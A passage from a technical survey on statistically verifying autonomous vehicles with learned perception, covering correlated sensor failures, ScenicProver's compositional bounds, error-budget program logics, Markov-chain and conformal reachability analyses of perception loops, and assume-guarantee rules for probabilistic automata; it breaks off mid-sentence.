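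Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined the testing strategy itself. For two subsystems that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, they show that

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

Multiplication loses most of its benefit unless the correlation ρ is about as small as p. In the paper's least demanding scenario, testing a perception system directly requires 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 36.9 billion.

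They then find that showing ρ is small enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Their formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when the data would contain only about three joint failures, but a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. To show that two subsystems rarely fail together, engineers have to run both together and count joint failures, and the usual 3/p rule applies to that count. For Mobileye's target with c = 1, each pair would need about 18 billion hours without a joint failure. Testing the subsystems separately takes little data because it doesn't measure the joint failure rate, which matters most.

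Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between small image-classification networks. On handwritten letters, two networks with the same training data had an error correlation of 0.71. Using separate training data reduced it to about 0.58, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, two networks that are each wrong on about 10% of images are both wrong on about 6.5%, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the savings in testing. A special training method brought the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results don't transfer directly to cameras, radar and lidar.

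Data from real sensors is now available. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
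| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent, even at close range. These misses are counted in single frames and include small or partly hidden objects, so they are far more common than dangerous failures. The correlation could be very different at the error rates that matter for safety.

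The predicted probability that both detectors miss an object depends heavily on which measure is assumed to stay constant. Within 10 metres, the same data give a c of about 1.8 and a ρ of about 0.16. Suppose two better detectors each miss 1 object in 10,000. If c stays at 1.8, both miss the same object with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, but if ρ stays at 0.16, the probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 900 times higher. The data provide no basis for choosing between these extrapolations.

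Mobileye's formula is sound, but the value of c that it needs is an untested engineering judgement. Separate sensors are still worth having because, if either can trigger braking, the Fréchet bound guarantees that the pair misses no more dangers than the better sensor alone. Any stronger claim requires evidence about both sensors failing together.

### ScenicProver

Vin and colleagues automate this kind of calculation in ScenicProver, which they revised in 2026. The user describes the traffic in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes, and divides the car into components with contracts. The user can then support each contract in one of three ways:

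- **Test.** The tool simulates a fixed number of random scenes, counts how many satisfy the contract, and calculates a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.
- **Proof.** The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. A contract with a valid proof holds with probability 1.
- **Assumption.** The user states a probability and a confidence, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

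ScenicProver combines the results with rules that Vin and colleagues prove sound, given independent evidence. Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds:

| Operation | Resulting probability | Resulting confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refinement (replace a contract with a weaker one) | p | c |
| Composition, conjunction, strong merge | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁c₂ |
| Weak merge | a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂ | c₁c₂ |

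The formula p₁ + p₂ − 1 is the union bound written in terms of success probabilities, so it holds however the components' failures depend on one another. Strong merge covers only cases where both contracts' assumptions hold.

Weak merge, a new operation, joins two contracts that cover different conditions, such as clear weather and everything else. The combined contract promises only that at least one of the two guarantees holds, which is enough if both contain the same error limit. Because no scene falls under both conditions, the tool can average the two failure probabilities, weighted by the share of scenes under each condition, instead of adding them. If the user has proved the first contract, the tool doesn't need these shares. It draws random scenes, counts each one the proof covers as a pass, and simulates only the rest.

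An emergency braking system uses the median of distance estimates from a car's radar, laser sensor and camera. The median is accurate whenever at least two of the sensors are. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. Both conditions hold in 35% of scenes, and a Lean proof shows that the median is accurate in those scenes. The tool tests the remaining 65%.

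Eight hours of simulation give a lower bound of 95.59% on the probability that the perception system satisfies its contract. The brakes have an assumed bound of 99%, and Lean proofs cover the controller and the step from the component contracts to the car keeping its distance. The car therefore keeps its distance with probability at least 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. ScenicProver exceeds the comparison figure of 91.55% within 15 minutes.

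Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but the full argument in their appendix uses the same assumed 99% for the brakes and the same proofs for the controller, and differs only in testing perception over all scenes. The 3-point gain therefore measures the benefit of weak merge with the sensor guarantees, and the study doesn't show how the method compares with a test of the whole car.

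A failure probability of up to 5.4% is also 54 times the 10⁻³ threshold used earlier for the braking car. Longer testing would barely help, because perception's measured success rate is 96.4%, and even unlimited simulation would raise the car's bound only to about 95.4%.

A simulated quadrotor flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer when it is too far away. It makes one estimate of its position from satellite navigation and another from a camera combined with motion sensors. When reception is good and the wind is moderate, as in 53% of scenes, Vin and colleagues assume limits on the errors of both estimates and on how far the quadrotor strays from its commands.

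The baseline here does test the whole system. In 8 hours it completed 1,752 flights without a violation, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of no violation, at 99.9% confidence. In the same time, the compositional analysis completed 1,738 flights without a violation and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because the proof covered them, which gives a bound of 99.81%.

The permitted failure probability fell by about half because the effective number of tests roughly doubled. More generally, a proof that covers a fraction a of scenes multiplies the effective number of tests by 1/(1 − a). Covering 90% of scenes would multiply it by ten, which helps but would still leave the permitted failure probability far above 10⁻⁹.

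The gain also depends on the assumed limits. If they failed in more than about 0.4% of the scenes they cover, the compositional argument would support a lower figure than plain testing. Nobody tested these limits, and the sensors in both studies are simplified models that add artificial errors to the true distance or position. The braking car's "machine learning-based camera", for example, is the true distance plus a little Gaussian noise. Vin and colleagues leave a larger industrial case study and the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

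Writing proofs has become much easier. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Using AI doesn't weaken the guarantee, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks each proof. But if a sensor guarantee is wrong, a correct proof based on it still gives a wrong bound, so the assumptions now deserve most of the scrutiny.

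### Whether old evidence survives a change

Vin and colleagues claim that composition lets engineers re-test only the component they changed. Their definition of soundness only partly supports this, because it defines the probability that a contract holds over the traces of the whole system, and those traces change when any component does.

A Lean proof covers every possible trace, so it still holds after the camera's network is retrained, but a tested bound on the brakes may not. Suppose the brakes fail in 1 of 10,000 full-braking orders when cold and 1 of 100 when hot. With the old network, they are hot for 1% of orders, and the overall failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the retrained network causes more frequent braking, and the brakes are hot for 10% of orders, the same brakes fail at a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than five times as often.

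Engineers can deal with this in two ways. They can bound the failure rate separately for hot and cold brakes, then measure how often the new car produces each condition. Or they can show that no condition relevant to the brakes has become more than k times as common, in which case the old bound multiplied by k is valid. In the example k is 10, which gives 2 × 10⁻³. Both methods need some driving with the new network, but only to record conditions, which takes far less driving than waiting for rare failures. Engineers also need to know which conditions affect the component, but for brakes the list is short.

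### Program logics with an error budget

Computer scientists have built the union bound into formal systems for proving programs correct. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, write

⊢_β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ

to mean that if condition Φ holds before program c runs, condition Ψ holds afterwards except with probability at most β. The central rule covers two programs run in sequence:

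if ⊢_β₁ c₁ : Φ ⇒ Ψ and ⊢_β₂ c₂ : Ψ ⇒ Θ, then ⊢_(β₁+β₂) c₁; c₂ : Φ ⇒ Θ.

A loop that runs k times accumulates an error of kβ, as in the earlier budget for five braking decisions. The conditions contain no probabilities, so the user can reason about them as in an ordinary program proof. Barthe and colleagues used the logic to verify the accuracy of programs that add random noise to data to protect privacy.

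Adding up errors can overstate the total when a program's path depends on chance. Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, address this with a logic called Eris, which treats permitted error as a budget that a proof can spend, save or divide. If the program picks a random whole number from 0 to N, and outcome i will later need a budget of E(i), the proof needs only the average at the start:

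[E(0) + E(1) + … + E(N)] / (N + 1).

For example, suppose a program picks a number from 0 to 10 and then performs that many operations, each of which may fail with probability 10⁻⁴. A proof that assumes the longest run bounds the probability of failure by 10⁻³, while Eris gives a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Aguirre and colleagues checked their results with a proof assistant and used Eris to bound the probability of collisions in hash functions, among other examples. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) extends the approach to programs that sample from continuous distributions, including the Gaussian.

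Multiplying probabilities requires a stricter rule. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Silva and Tassarotti, 2024) allows a proof to multiply the outcome probabilities of two programs running in parallel if they share no randomness. If both read the same random value, the proof must first consider each possible value separately. The paper also shows that the order in which a computer runs its tasks can create a correlation between programs that share no data, which could affect camera and radar software running on one processor.

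These logics suit code because a programmer knows where the randomness comes from. A random-number generator has a specified distribution, so the first β in a proof can be derived mathematically. For a camera, whose errors have no specified distribution, that β has to come from tests.

The logic of Barthe and colleagues also requires β to hold for every starting state that satisfies Φ, while a test on randomly chosen images gives an average over states. If a program consults the camera only after the radar has failed, many of the images will show snow, and the average over all traffic no longer applies. A bound for every state would let engineers reuse the camera's β in any program, but, as explained earlier, no useful method can provide one for every possible image without assumptions about the data. ScenicProver avoids this problem by taking all its probabilities over the traces of one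 particular system, so its tested bounds may no longer hold if that system changes.

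## Verifying a control loop that contains learned perception

If a single perception error counts as a failure, engineers can still bound a control loop's failure probability by adding up error probabilities. Everything before the first error is error-free, so summing the error probabilities along the error-free run gives a sound bound. But learned perception makes errors often, and the car survives most of them. A useful bound therefore has to count only the harmful patterns of errors, and every error after the first happens in a state that earlier errors helped to produce.

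The artificial detector described earlier, which detects an obstacle more reliably as the car gets closer, is an extreme example. Suppose it controls the car in the earlier braking encounter, and each detection triggers half a second of full braking. At the starting gap of 50 metres, it detects the obstacle only 18% of the time. Along the error-free run, the five probabilities of a miss add up to 2.4, so the union bound is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1.

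Following every possible sequence of detections and misses shows that the car actually breaks the 5-metre rule in 73% of encounters. If it detects the obstacle on the first reading, it reaches the 40-metre mark at 16 metres per second and then breaks the rule 31% of the time, compared with 20 metres per second and 82% if it misses.

### Replacing perception with a table

That calculation used a Markov chain, which consists of a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its current state. In the example, a state is a combination of gap and speed.

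To build such a chain, an analyst replaces the camera and its network with a table α, in which α(s)(y) is the probability that perception reports y when the true state is s. If the controller turns y into a command g(y), and the car's dynamics turn a state and a command into the next state f(s, g(y)), the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s)(y) over every report y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

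A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, can then calculate the probability of ever reaching an error state. The table's size depends on the number of states and reports, not on the size of the network, so the method works for networks of any size.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies this to TaxiNet, the perception network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The analysis sorts distance into five classes and heading into three, and adds an error state for an aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35 degrees. On 11,108 labelled images, the network identifies the heading class correctly 67.5% of the time when the aircraft points roughly straight ahead, 95.7% when turned one way and 51.6% when turned the other.

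The chain treats these proportions as exact. For example, the network did not report the opposite direction for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft turned one way, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the probability is at most 0.14%. The mistake matters because the controller would correct the heading in the wrong direction.

### When the table is uncertain

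An interval Markov model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. The transition probabilities from each state can take any values in their ranges that add up to 1, and the model checker computes the highest failure probability these values allow. If the true transition probabilities lie within the ranges, the true failure probability can't be higher than this.

Cleaveland and colleagues build such a model for emergency braking from the intervals described earlier, one for each distance bin. To account for changes within a bin, they fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how far it rises or falls across the bin, and extend both ends of the bin's interval by that amount.

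For the artificial detector, the true range in a bin from 30 to 40 metres is 38% to 62%. Plenty of evenly spread data would give a narrow interval around 50% before widening and about 25% to 75% afterwards, twice as wide as necessary. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider before widening.

They also tested the method with a real object detector in the driving simulator CARLA. To build the model, they collected 181,000 readings from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, and it crashed 330 times. The true collision probability is therefore between 62% and 70%, at 95% confidence. This crash rate would be unacceptable in a real car, but it makes the predictions easy to check.

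The method's predicted intervals contained this whole range for every bin width tried. Without widening, the intervals contained it only when the bins were narrow, and the predictions of a model built from raw proportions never contained it. Whether the result is right can therefore depend on the uncertainty in a table. Peper and colleagues also build interval models from recorded runs, then test them against new environments.

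### Keeping track of changing conditions

Confidence intervals don't help if the table mixes conditions in which the network behaves very differently. TaxiNet identifies the heading class correctly in 91% of bright images but 54% of dark ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate chain for each condition and describes an operation as a sequence of scenarios, each consisting of one condition that lasts a fixed number of steps.

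They compress each scenario into a summary (A, b). The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that a system starting in state s survives the scenario and ends in state s′, and b(s) is the probability that it reaches the error state along the way. If P is the chain's table of transition probabilities, written as a matrix with the error state last, and the scenario lasts H steps, then

P^H = [A b; 0 1],

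where the semicolon separates the rows. The bottom row means that the system can't leave the error state.

Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The system either fails in the first scenario, with probability b₁, or survives it and fails in the second, with probability A₁b₂. The rule is exact for the model, and it handles feedback because each summary includes the states the system might end in as well as a failure probability.

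The failure probability also depends on where the system starts. If x lists the probabilities of starting in each state, the failure probability is x · b, the average of the entries of b weighted by x. Because this formula is linear, standard software can quickly find the worst x that meets given conditions. For a permitted failure probability ε, the acceptable choices of x are exactly those with x · b ≤ ε.

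Watson and colleagues analysed TaxiNet over two scenarios of 20 steps each. The table gives the worst-case probability of leaving the safe area when the aircraft starts in the stated position with at least 90% probability:

| Light | Centred and straight | Near the centre line | Far right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
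| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The last row uses a single table for all images, which amounts to drawing the lighting conditions at random at every step, although real lighting lasts longer than one step. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the single table therefore overstates the risk of a bright run tenfold and understates the risk of a dark run by nearly half.

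The starting position matters too. In bright light, an aircraft that always starts centred and straight fails only about 0.9% of the time. Most of the 3% failure rate comes from the remaining 10% of starts, which may be anywhere, including a position from which the aircraft fails 22% of the time. This helps explain why darkness is worse at the beginning than at the end. A badly placed aircraft has time to recover if the first half is bright, but in the dark, an aircraft in the worst starting position fails within 20 steps 83% of the time.

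The absolute figures mean less than these comparisons because the model has only 15 working states and simplified aircraft dynamics. Watson and colleagues say their error probabilities should be taken with "a grain of salt". Their summaries still save time. Computing them for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop, after which the team could analyse any sequence with little further work. PRISM took 482 seconds to compute the failure probabilities for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

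### When the order of scenarios is unknown

The composition rule needs a known sequence, but an aircraft may meet light and shade in any order. Watson and colleagues therefore add what they call acceleration rules. These use statements of the form

{φ} C {ψ} {ε},

which means that if the starting probabilities satisfy condition φ, scenario C fails with probability at most ε, and the probabilities among the surviving runs satisfy ψ. Two scenarios can follow one another if the first one's ψ implies the second one's φ. If their failure bounds are ε and ε′, the combined bound is 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

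If a scenario preserves φ, so that ψ and φ are the same, the rule applies again and again. The bound for k repetitions is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If several scenarios preserve the same φ with the same ε, this bound covers any sequence of k of them, in any order. The bound doesn't assume that failures are independent, though its formula looks like the one for independent failures. Condition φ limits how bad a starting point one scenario can leave for the next.

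A small example from the paper shows how much accuracy the rule gives up. A system has two working states and the summary

A = [0.6 0.2; 0.2 0.7], b = [0.2; 0.1].

From the first state, for instance, it stays there with probability 0.6, moves to the second state with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.2. Condition φ limits each state's starting probability to at most 0.7. The worst start is therefore (0.7, 0.3), which gives a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper prints a bound of 0.15, which is too low for that start, but the rules do not depend on this figure.

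After one run from this start, the surviving systems are in the two states with probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.42, so φ still holds. For two runs, b₁ + A₁b₂ is [0.34; 0.21], which gives an exact failure probability of 0.301. The acceleration rule gives 1 − 0.83², or 0.311. This is slightly higher because the rule applies the worst-start failure probability of 0.17 to both runs, while systems that survive the first run fail in the second with probability 0.158. After ten runs, the exact failure probability is 0.802 and the rule gives 0.845.

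To apply the rule, an analyst must find a φ that every scenario preserves. Watson and colleagues choose an ε and let φ be the condition that any scenario started now would fail with probability at most ε. A solver checks whether the scenarios preserve this condition, and if they don't, the team tries a higher ε. For TaxiNet in constant bright light, the scenarios preserve the condition at ε = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%.

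With any mixture of light and dark, the team uses ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 52% after two scenarios and 97% after ten. (The table's 55.1% for two dark scenarios does not contradict this, because it allows some starts that φ excludes.)

The results for a simulated racing car are more mixed. Its track consists of straight segments, right turns and left turns. On straight segments alone, the rule proves that the car never fails from a wide range of starts, for a track of any length. For straight segments and right turns in any order, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 13% per segment, or 43% after four.

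Once left turns are included, the lowest useful ε the team found is 0.74. The bound on failure probability is then 93% after two segments and 99.5% after four, which makes it almost uninformative. The car is bad at left turns, with a 33.8% probability of failure over four in a row from a good start, compared with 6.9% for four right turns. But much of the gap between 33.8% and 99.5% comes from the rule, which uses one condition for all three segment types and assumes the worst start every time. For short tracks, engineers would do better to compute the failure probability of every sequence exactly. Four segments of three types give only 81 sequences, and each takes a few matrix multiplications.

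### Conformal bounds and reachable sets

Engineers can also use reachability analysis, which needs no table of error probabilities. They take an error bound from conformal prediction, treat it as a hard limit, and compute every state the system could then reach. If none of these states is dangerous, no pattern of errors within the limit can cause an accident.

Suppose the camera's error is at most 2 metres and the braking car's controller brakes whenever the estimate is below 50 metres. At a gap of 50 metres, the estimate is between 48 and 52, so the car may or may not brake. The analysis has to follow both branches. The car reaches 40 metres at 16 metres per second if it brakes and 20 if it doesn't. There the estimate is at most 42, so the car brakes from then on in both branches and stops either 20 or 10 metres from the obstacle, which satisfies the 5-metre rule. The same proof works for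 any error limit below 10 metres. It fails at 10 metres because the car might then leave the brakes off at 40 metres as well.

The car can leave the computed sets only if some error exceeds its limit. So if all errors in a run stay within their limits with probability at least 95%, the car stays within the sets with at least that probability. Successive errors don't have to be independent, but the 95% must apply to the whole run.

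One way to get such a bound is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the permitted miss probability α among the steps. With T = 100 steps and α = 0.05, each step is allowed a miss probability of only 0.0005, so conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 calibration runs.

Engineers can avoid the split by scoring each run by its largest error. Whole runs are then the exchangeable cases, and 19 of them are enough for a 95% bound, regardless of how the errors within a run depend on one another. But the same limit then applies everywhere. If the camera can be wrong by 5 metres at long range but only by half a metre at close range, the analysis must allow for 5-metre errors at close range too. A refinement weights the time steps differently within the score, so the limit can change over time.

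*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines a bound for the whole run with an estimate of how often randomly chosen starting states are safe. Its theorem assumes the conformal guarantee holds for every fixed starting state. The standard conformal guarantee holds only on average, so engineers would have to justify this assumption separately.

### Error limits that depend on the state

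The time elapsed in a run is often a poor predictor of how large perception errors will be. A laser sensor may be less accurate near a corner, for example, and different cars reach the corner at different times. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues) therefore divides the state space into regions and calibrates a separate error limit for each one. A run's score for a region is its largest perception error there.

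If region i has a miss probability of at most αᵢ over the whole run, the union bound limits the total miss probability to the sum of the αᵢ. This sum has one term per region instead of one per time step. Splitting a total of 0.05 equally among seven regions requires at least 139 calibration runs for each region. The first version of the method, in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, gave every region the same share. The later version can give a larger share to regions with large errors, where doing so tightens the error bound most.

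A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. It favours tight limits in regions that the system visits often and early, because early uncertainty grows through the rest of the analysis. Geng and colleagues choose the regions with one set of runs and calibrate the limits with another, because the algorithm could otherwise pick regions whose errors happened to be small in the calibration data.

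Regions make the reachability analysis harder because when a set of possible states overlaps two regions, the tool has to follow a separate branch for each. Controllers cause branching too, as in the braking example. When there are too many branches, the team groups those whose sets have nearby midpoints and replaces each group with one larger set. The result remains sound because the larger set contains every state in the original sets, but it may also contain states that the system can't reach.

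They tested the method on two systems with a target of 95%. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from images. The other system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner using a laser sensor. The comparison method sets a limit for each time step. Smaller sets are better:

| System and method | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error limits | Verification time |
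| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, best time-based result | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, best time-based result | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the region-based sets are 21% smaller than the time-based ones, but they took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, they were much larger than the time-based sets. For the racing car, the difference in size is negligible, but the analysis with regions proved a slightly larger distance from the wall (21 centimetres instead of 20), and more test runs stayed within the error limits.

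Merging branches helped more. With a limit of 25 branches, the racing car's analysis took 49 hours and proved that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the wall. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and proved 21 centimetres. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the time without increasing the proven distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before the number of branches gets very large.

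A guarantee of 95% is far too weak for braking. To meet the earlier threshold of 10⁻³ with seven equal regions, engineers would need at least 6,999 calibration runs, more than twice the 2,995 collision-free encounters that would show directly that the system meets it. The two numbers are comparable because each calibration run is a complete run of the whole system. For Mountain Car, the team calibrated the limits with 1,500 runs. If none of those runs had failed, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure probability was at most 0.2%, without any calibration.

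Unlike a count of failures, reachable sets show where the car could be at each moment and how much room it has left, which helps with monitoring and with planning around other vehicles. But if engineers only want a failure probability for the conditions they have already sampled, direct testing can give a stronger result for less work.

### Putting a model of the camera in the loop

Another option is to keep the perception network and use a second network to generate its input images. The verification tool can then analyse the image generator, perception, controller and dynamics together. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state, and tests it on a braking system in CARLA. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds random inputs, so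 one state can produce many images, and computes sets that cover every permitted value of those inputs.

Using an image generator in the proof avoids summarising perception with an error rate or limit, but the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. A generator with one image per state can't show the same position once in low sun and once in rain. A generator with random inputs can, but only if it learned to produce both. Engineers would still need to test how closely the generated images match real ones and include any mismatch in the final probability.

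### Are successive errors independent?

A Markov chain with one table assumes that errors in successive frames are independent given the state. This is often false. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) study a car that brakes fully as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold and keeps braking until it stops. The car hits the obstacle only if every estimate in the last stretch before the braking point is too high.

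Because consecutive frames are "certainly not independent", Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the upper Fréchet bound, which limits the probability of several events all happening to the smallest of their individual probabilities. If five estimates are each too high 10% of the time, the bound on all five being too high at once is 1 in 10, while assuming independence would give 1 in 100,000.

Their bound can still be useful if one reading is very reliable. In their example, engineers show that the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and that the probability of missing an obstacle at one particular distance is below 0.001. The collision rate is then below 1 per 100,000 km, whatever happens in the other frames, because a single good reading is enough to stop that car. The car in the running example, however, reconsiders its decision every half-second, so one good reading does not guarantee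 that it will stop.

Chains can represent some dependence if the analyst adds its cause to the state. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception, explains which causes need this. If rain interferes with the sensor, successive errors in locating an oncoming car can be independent as long as the analysis accounts for the rain. If the car has an awkwardly reflective surface, the same error will recur because that surface stays in view. The chain would then need an extra state for a hard-to-locate car that lasts for the whole encounter.

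In its study of TaxiNet, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* adds a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong, after which the system takes another picture. The check rejects 17.9% of images. The model treats each new picture as an independent draw, so three rejections in a row should happen in 0.6% of cases. But if the check rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, the next picture will be just as dark, and the true figure could be close to 17.9%.

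Simulated driving suggests that the length of a run of missed detections can matter more than how often misses occur. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate to about 75% reduced collisions, but raising it further made no difference. The length of the runs of missed detections had a much stronger effect. An analyst could account for these runs by adding the number of consecutive misses to the state, but would then need labelled sequences of frames instead of separate images.

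### Data from one loop, guarantees for another

The conformal method requires the calibration runs and the runs covered by the guarantee to come from the same distribution, although it doesn't assume that frames are independent. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* therefore requires the same controller in both sets of runs and leaves different controllers to future work. A new controller might take the racing car closer to the inside of the corner, where the sensor makes larger errors. The old limit for that region would then be too low, even with the same sensor and network.

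Tables are easier to reuse because they give probabilities for each state instead of for a whole run. In principle, the same table works with any controller, provided the state includes everything that affects perception. Cleaveland and colleagues rely on this when they collect images at 6 metres per second and predict what happens when a car approaches at 20. Their model assumes that detection depends on distance but not speed. The predictions held up in the simulator, but on a real road motion blur could make detection worse at the higher speed, and the intervals would not account for that.

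In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu responds to the concern about unrepresentative data by calling the TaxiNet result an average-case analysis and arguing that a system should be safe at least in the average case. This is a sensible minimum requirement. Failing it can justify rejecting a system, but passing it doesn't establish a bound for other conditions.

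In their Mountain Car experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the network on clear images, then applied the same blur to the images in both the calibration and test runs. They describe this as a test under distribution shift because the training images weren't blurred. The experiment shows that the method can set valid limits for a network working in worse conditions than it was trained for. Testing whether the limits still hold when conditions change after calibration would require calibrating on clear images and testing on blurred ones.

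## Verifying interacting components whose probabilities are known only as ranges

The interval Markov models in the previous section each describe a whole control loop, which works only when the loop is small. If the camera, the controller, the brakes and the vehicle ahead each have 100 states, the combined model can have 100 million, and adding a radar with 100 states raises that to 10 billion. Compositional verification is meant to avoid this growth, called state explosion, by analysing each component separately under stated assumptions about the others.

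### Probabilistic automata

A probabilistic automaton models one component as a set of states. Each state has one or more labelled actions, and each action leads to a random next state with given probabilities. When several actions are available, the model does not specify which one is taken, so it can include a driver or traffic pattern whose behaviour is unknown. A strategy is a rule for choosing among the actions, which may be randomized and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A system satisfies a requirement if the requirement holds under every strategy.

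Two automata running in parallel must take any action they share together, and each then draws its own next state. These draws are independent given the current states, so their probabilities multiply. If snow affects both the camera and the radar, the model must therefore include the weather in its state.

*Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a sensor that shuts down a device when it detects a fault. The sensor should send a warning before the shutdown signal but omits the warning 20% of the time. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and 90% of the time without one. The combined system fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

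### The assume-guarantee rule

For systems too large to combine, Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove a rule with two premises:

- component M₁ satisfies A;
- component M₂ satisfies G under every strategy for which A holds.

M₁ and M₂ running together therefore satisfy G. In the example, A is "the warning comes before the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8", and G is "the device fails with probability at most 0.02".

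An ordinary model checker can't verify the second premise, because it finds the worst case for one requirement at a time. The device's worst failure probability is 10%, which occurs if no warning ever comes, but a strategy that never gives a warning violates A and is therefore irrelevant. The tool has to check whether any single strategy gives a warning at least 80% of the time and makes the device fail more than 2% of the time. This is called multi-objective model checking, and linear programming can do it efficiently. Here the failure probability is 0.1 × (1 − the probability of a warning), which is at most 2% when warnings come at least 80% of the time, so no such strategy exists and the premise holds.

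The rule can be applied repeatedly. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, illustrate this with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

1. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
2. If collisions have probability below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If the message is broadcast with probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

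The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. The three numbers should not be multiplied, because each statement already accounts for the failures before it. For example, a receiver that catches 87.5% of broadcast messages would satisfy the third statement, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

The components of a braking car form a loop, so each component's assumption may depend on another's guarantee. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a circular rule for this case, which requires one guarantee that holds without assumptions about the other components. For example, suppose the controller keeps the car below 20 metres per second whatever the camera reports. At those speeds the camera rarely gives two bad readings in a row, and with so few bad readings the controller rarely lets the car get too close. The rule combines these three statements into a bound for the whole loop.

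Kwiatkowska and colleagues added their method to the model checker PRISM and used it to verify some systems that were too large to analyse as a whole. The checks are automatic once someone has supplied the assumptions. Choosing A is often the difficult part, because the second premise fails if A is too weak and the first fails if it is too strong.

### Three meanings of a range

All this requires exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Mertens and colleagues extended the rules to uncertain ones, first in the 2025 paper and then in a longer version, *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026). Much depends on what a range means. "Between 0.1 and 0.9" could describe

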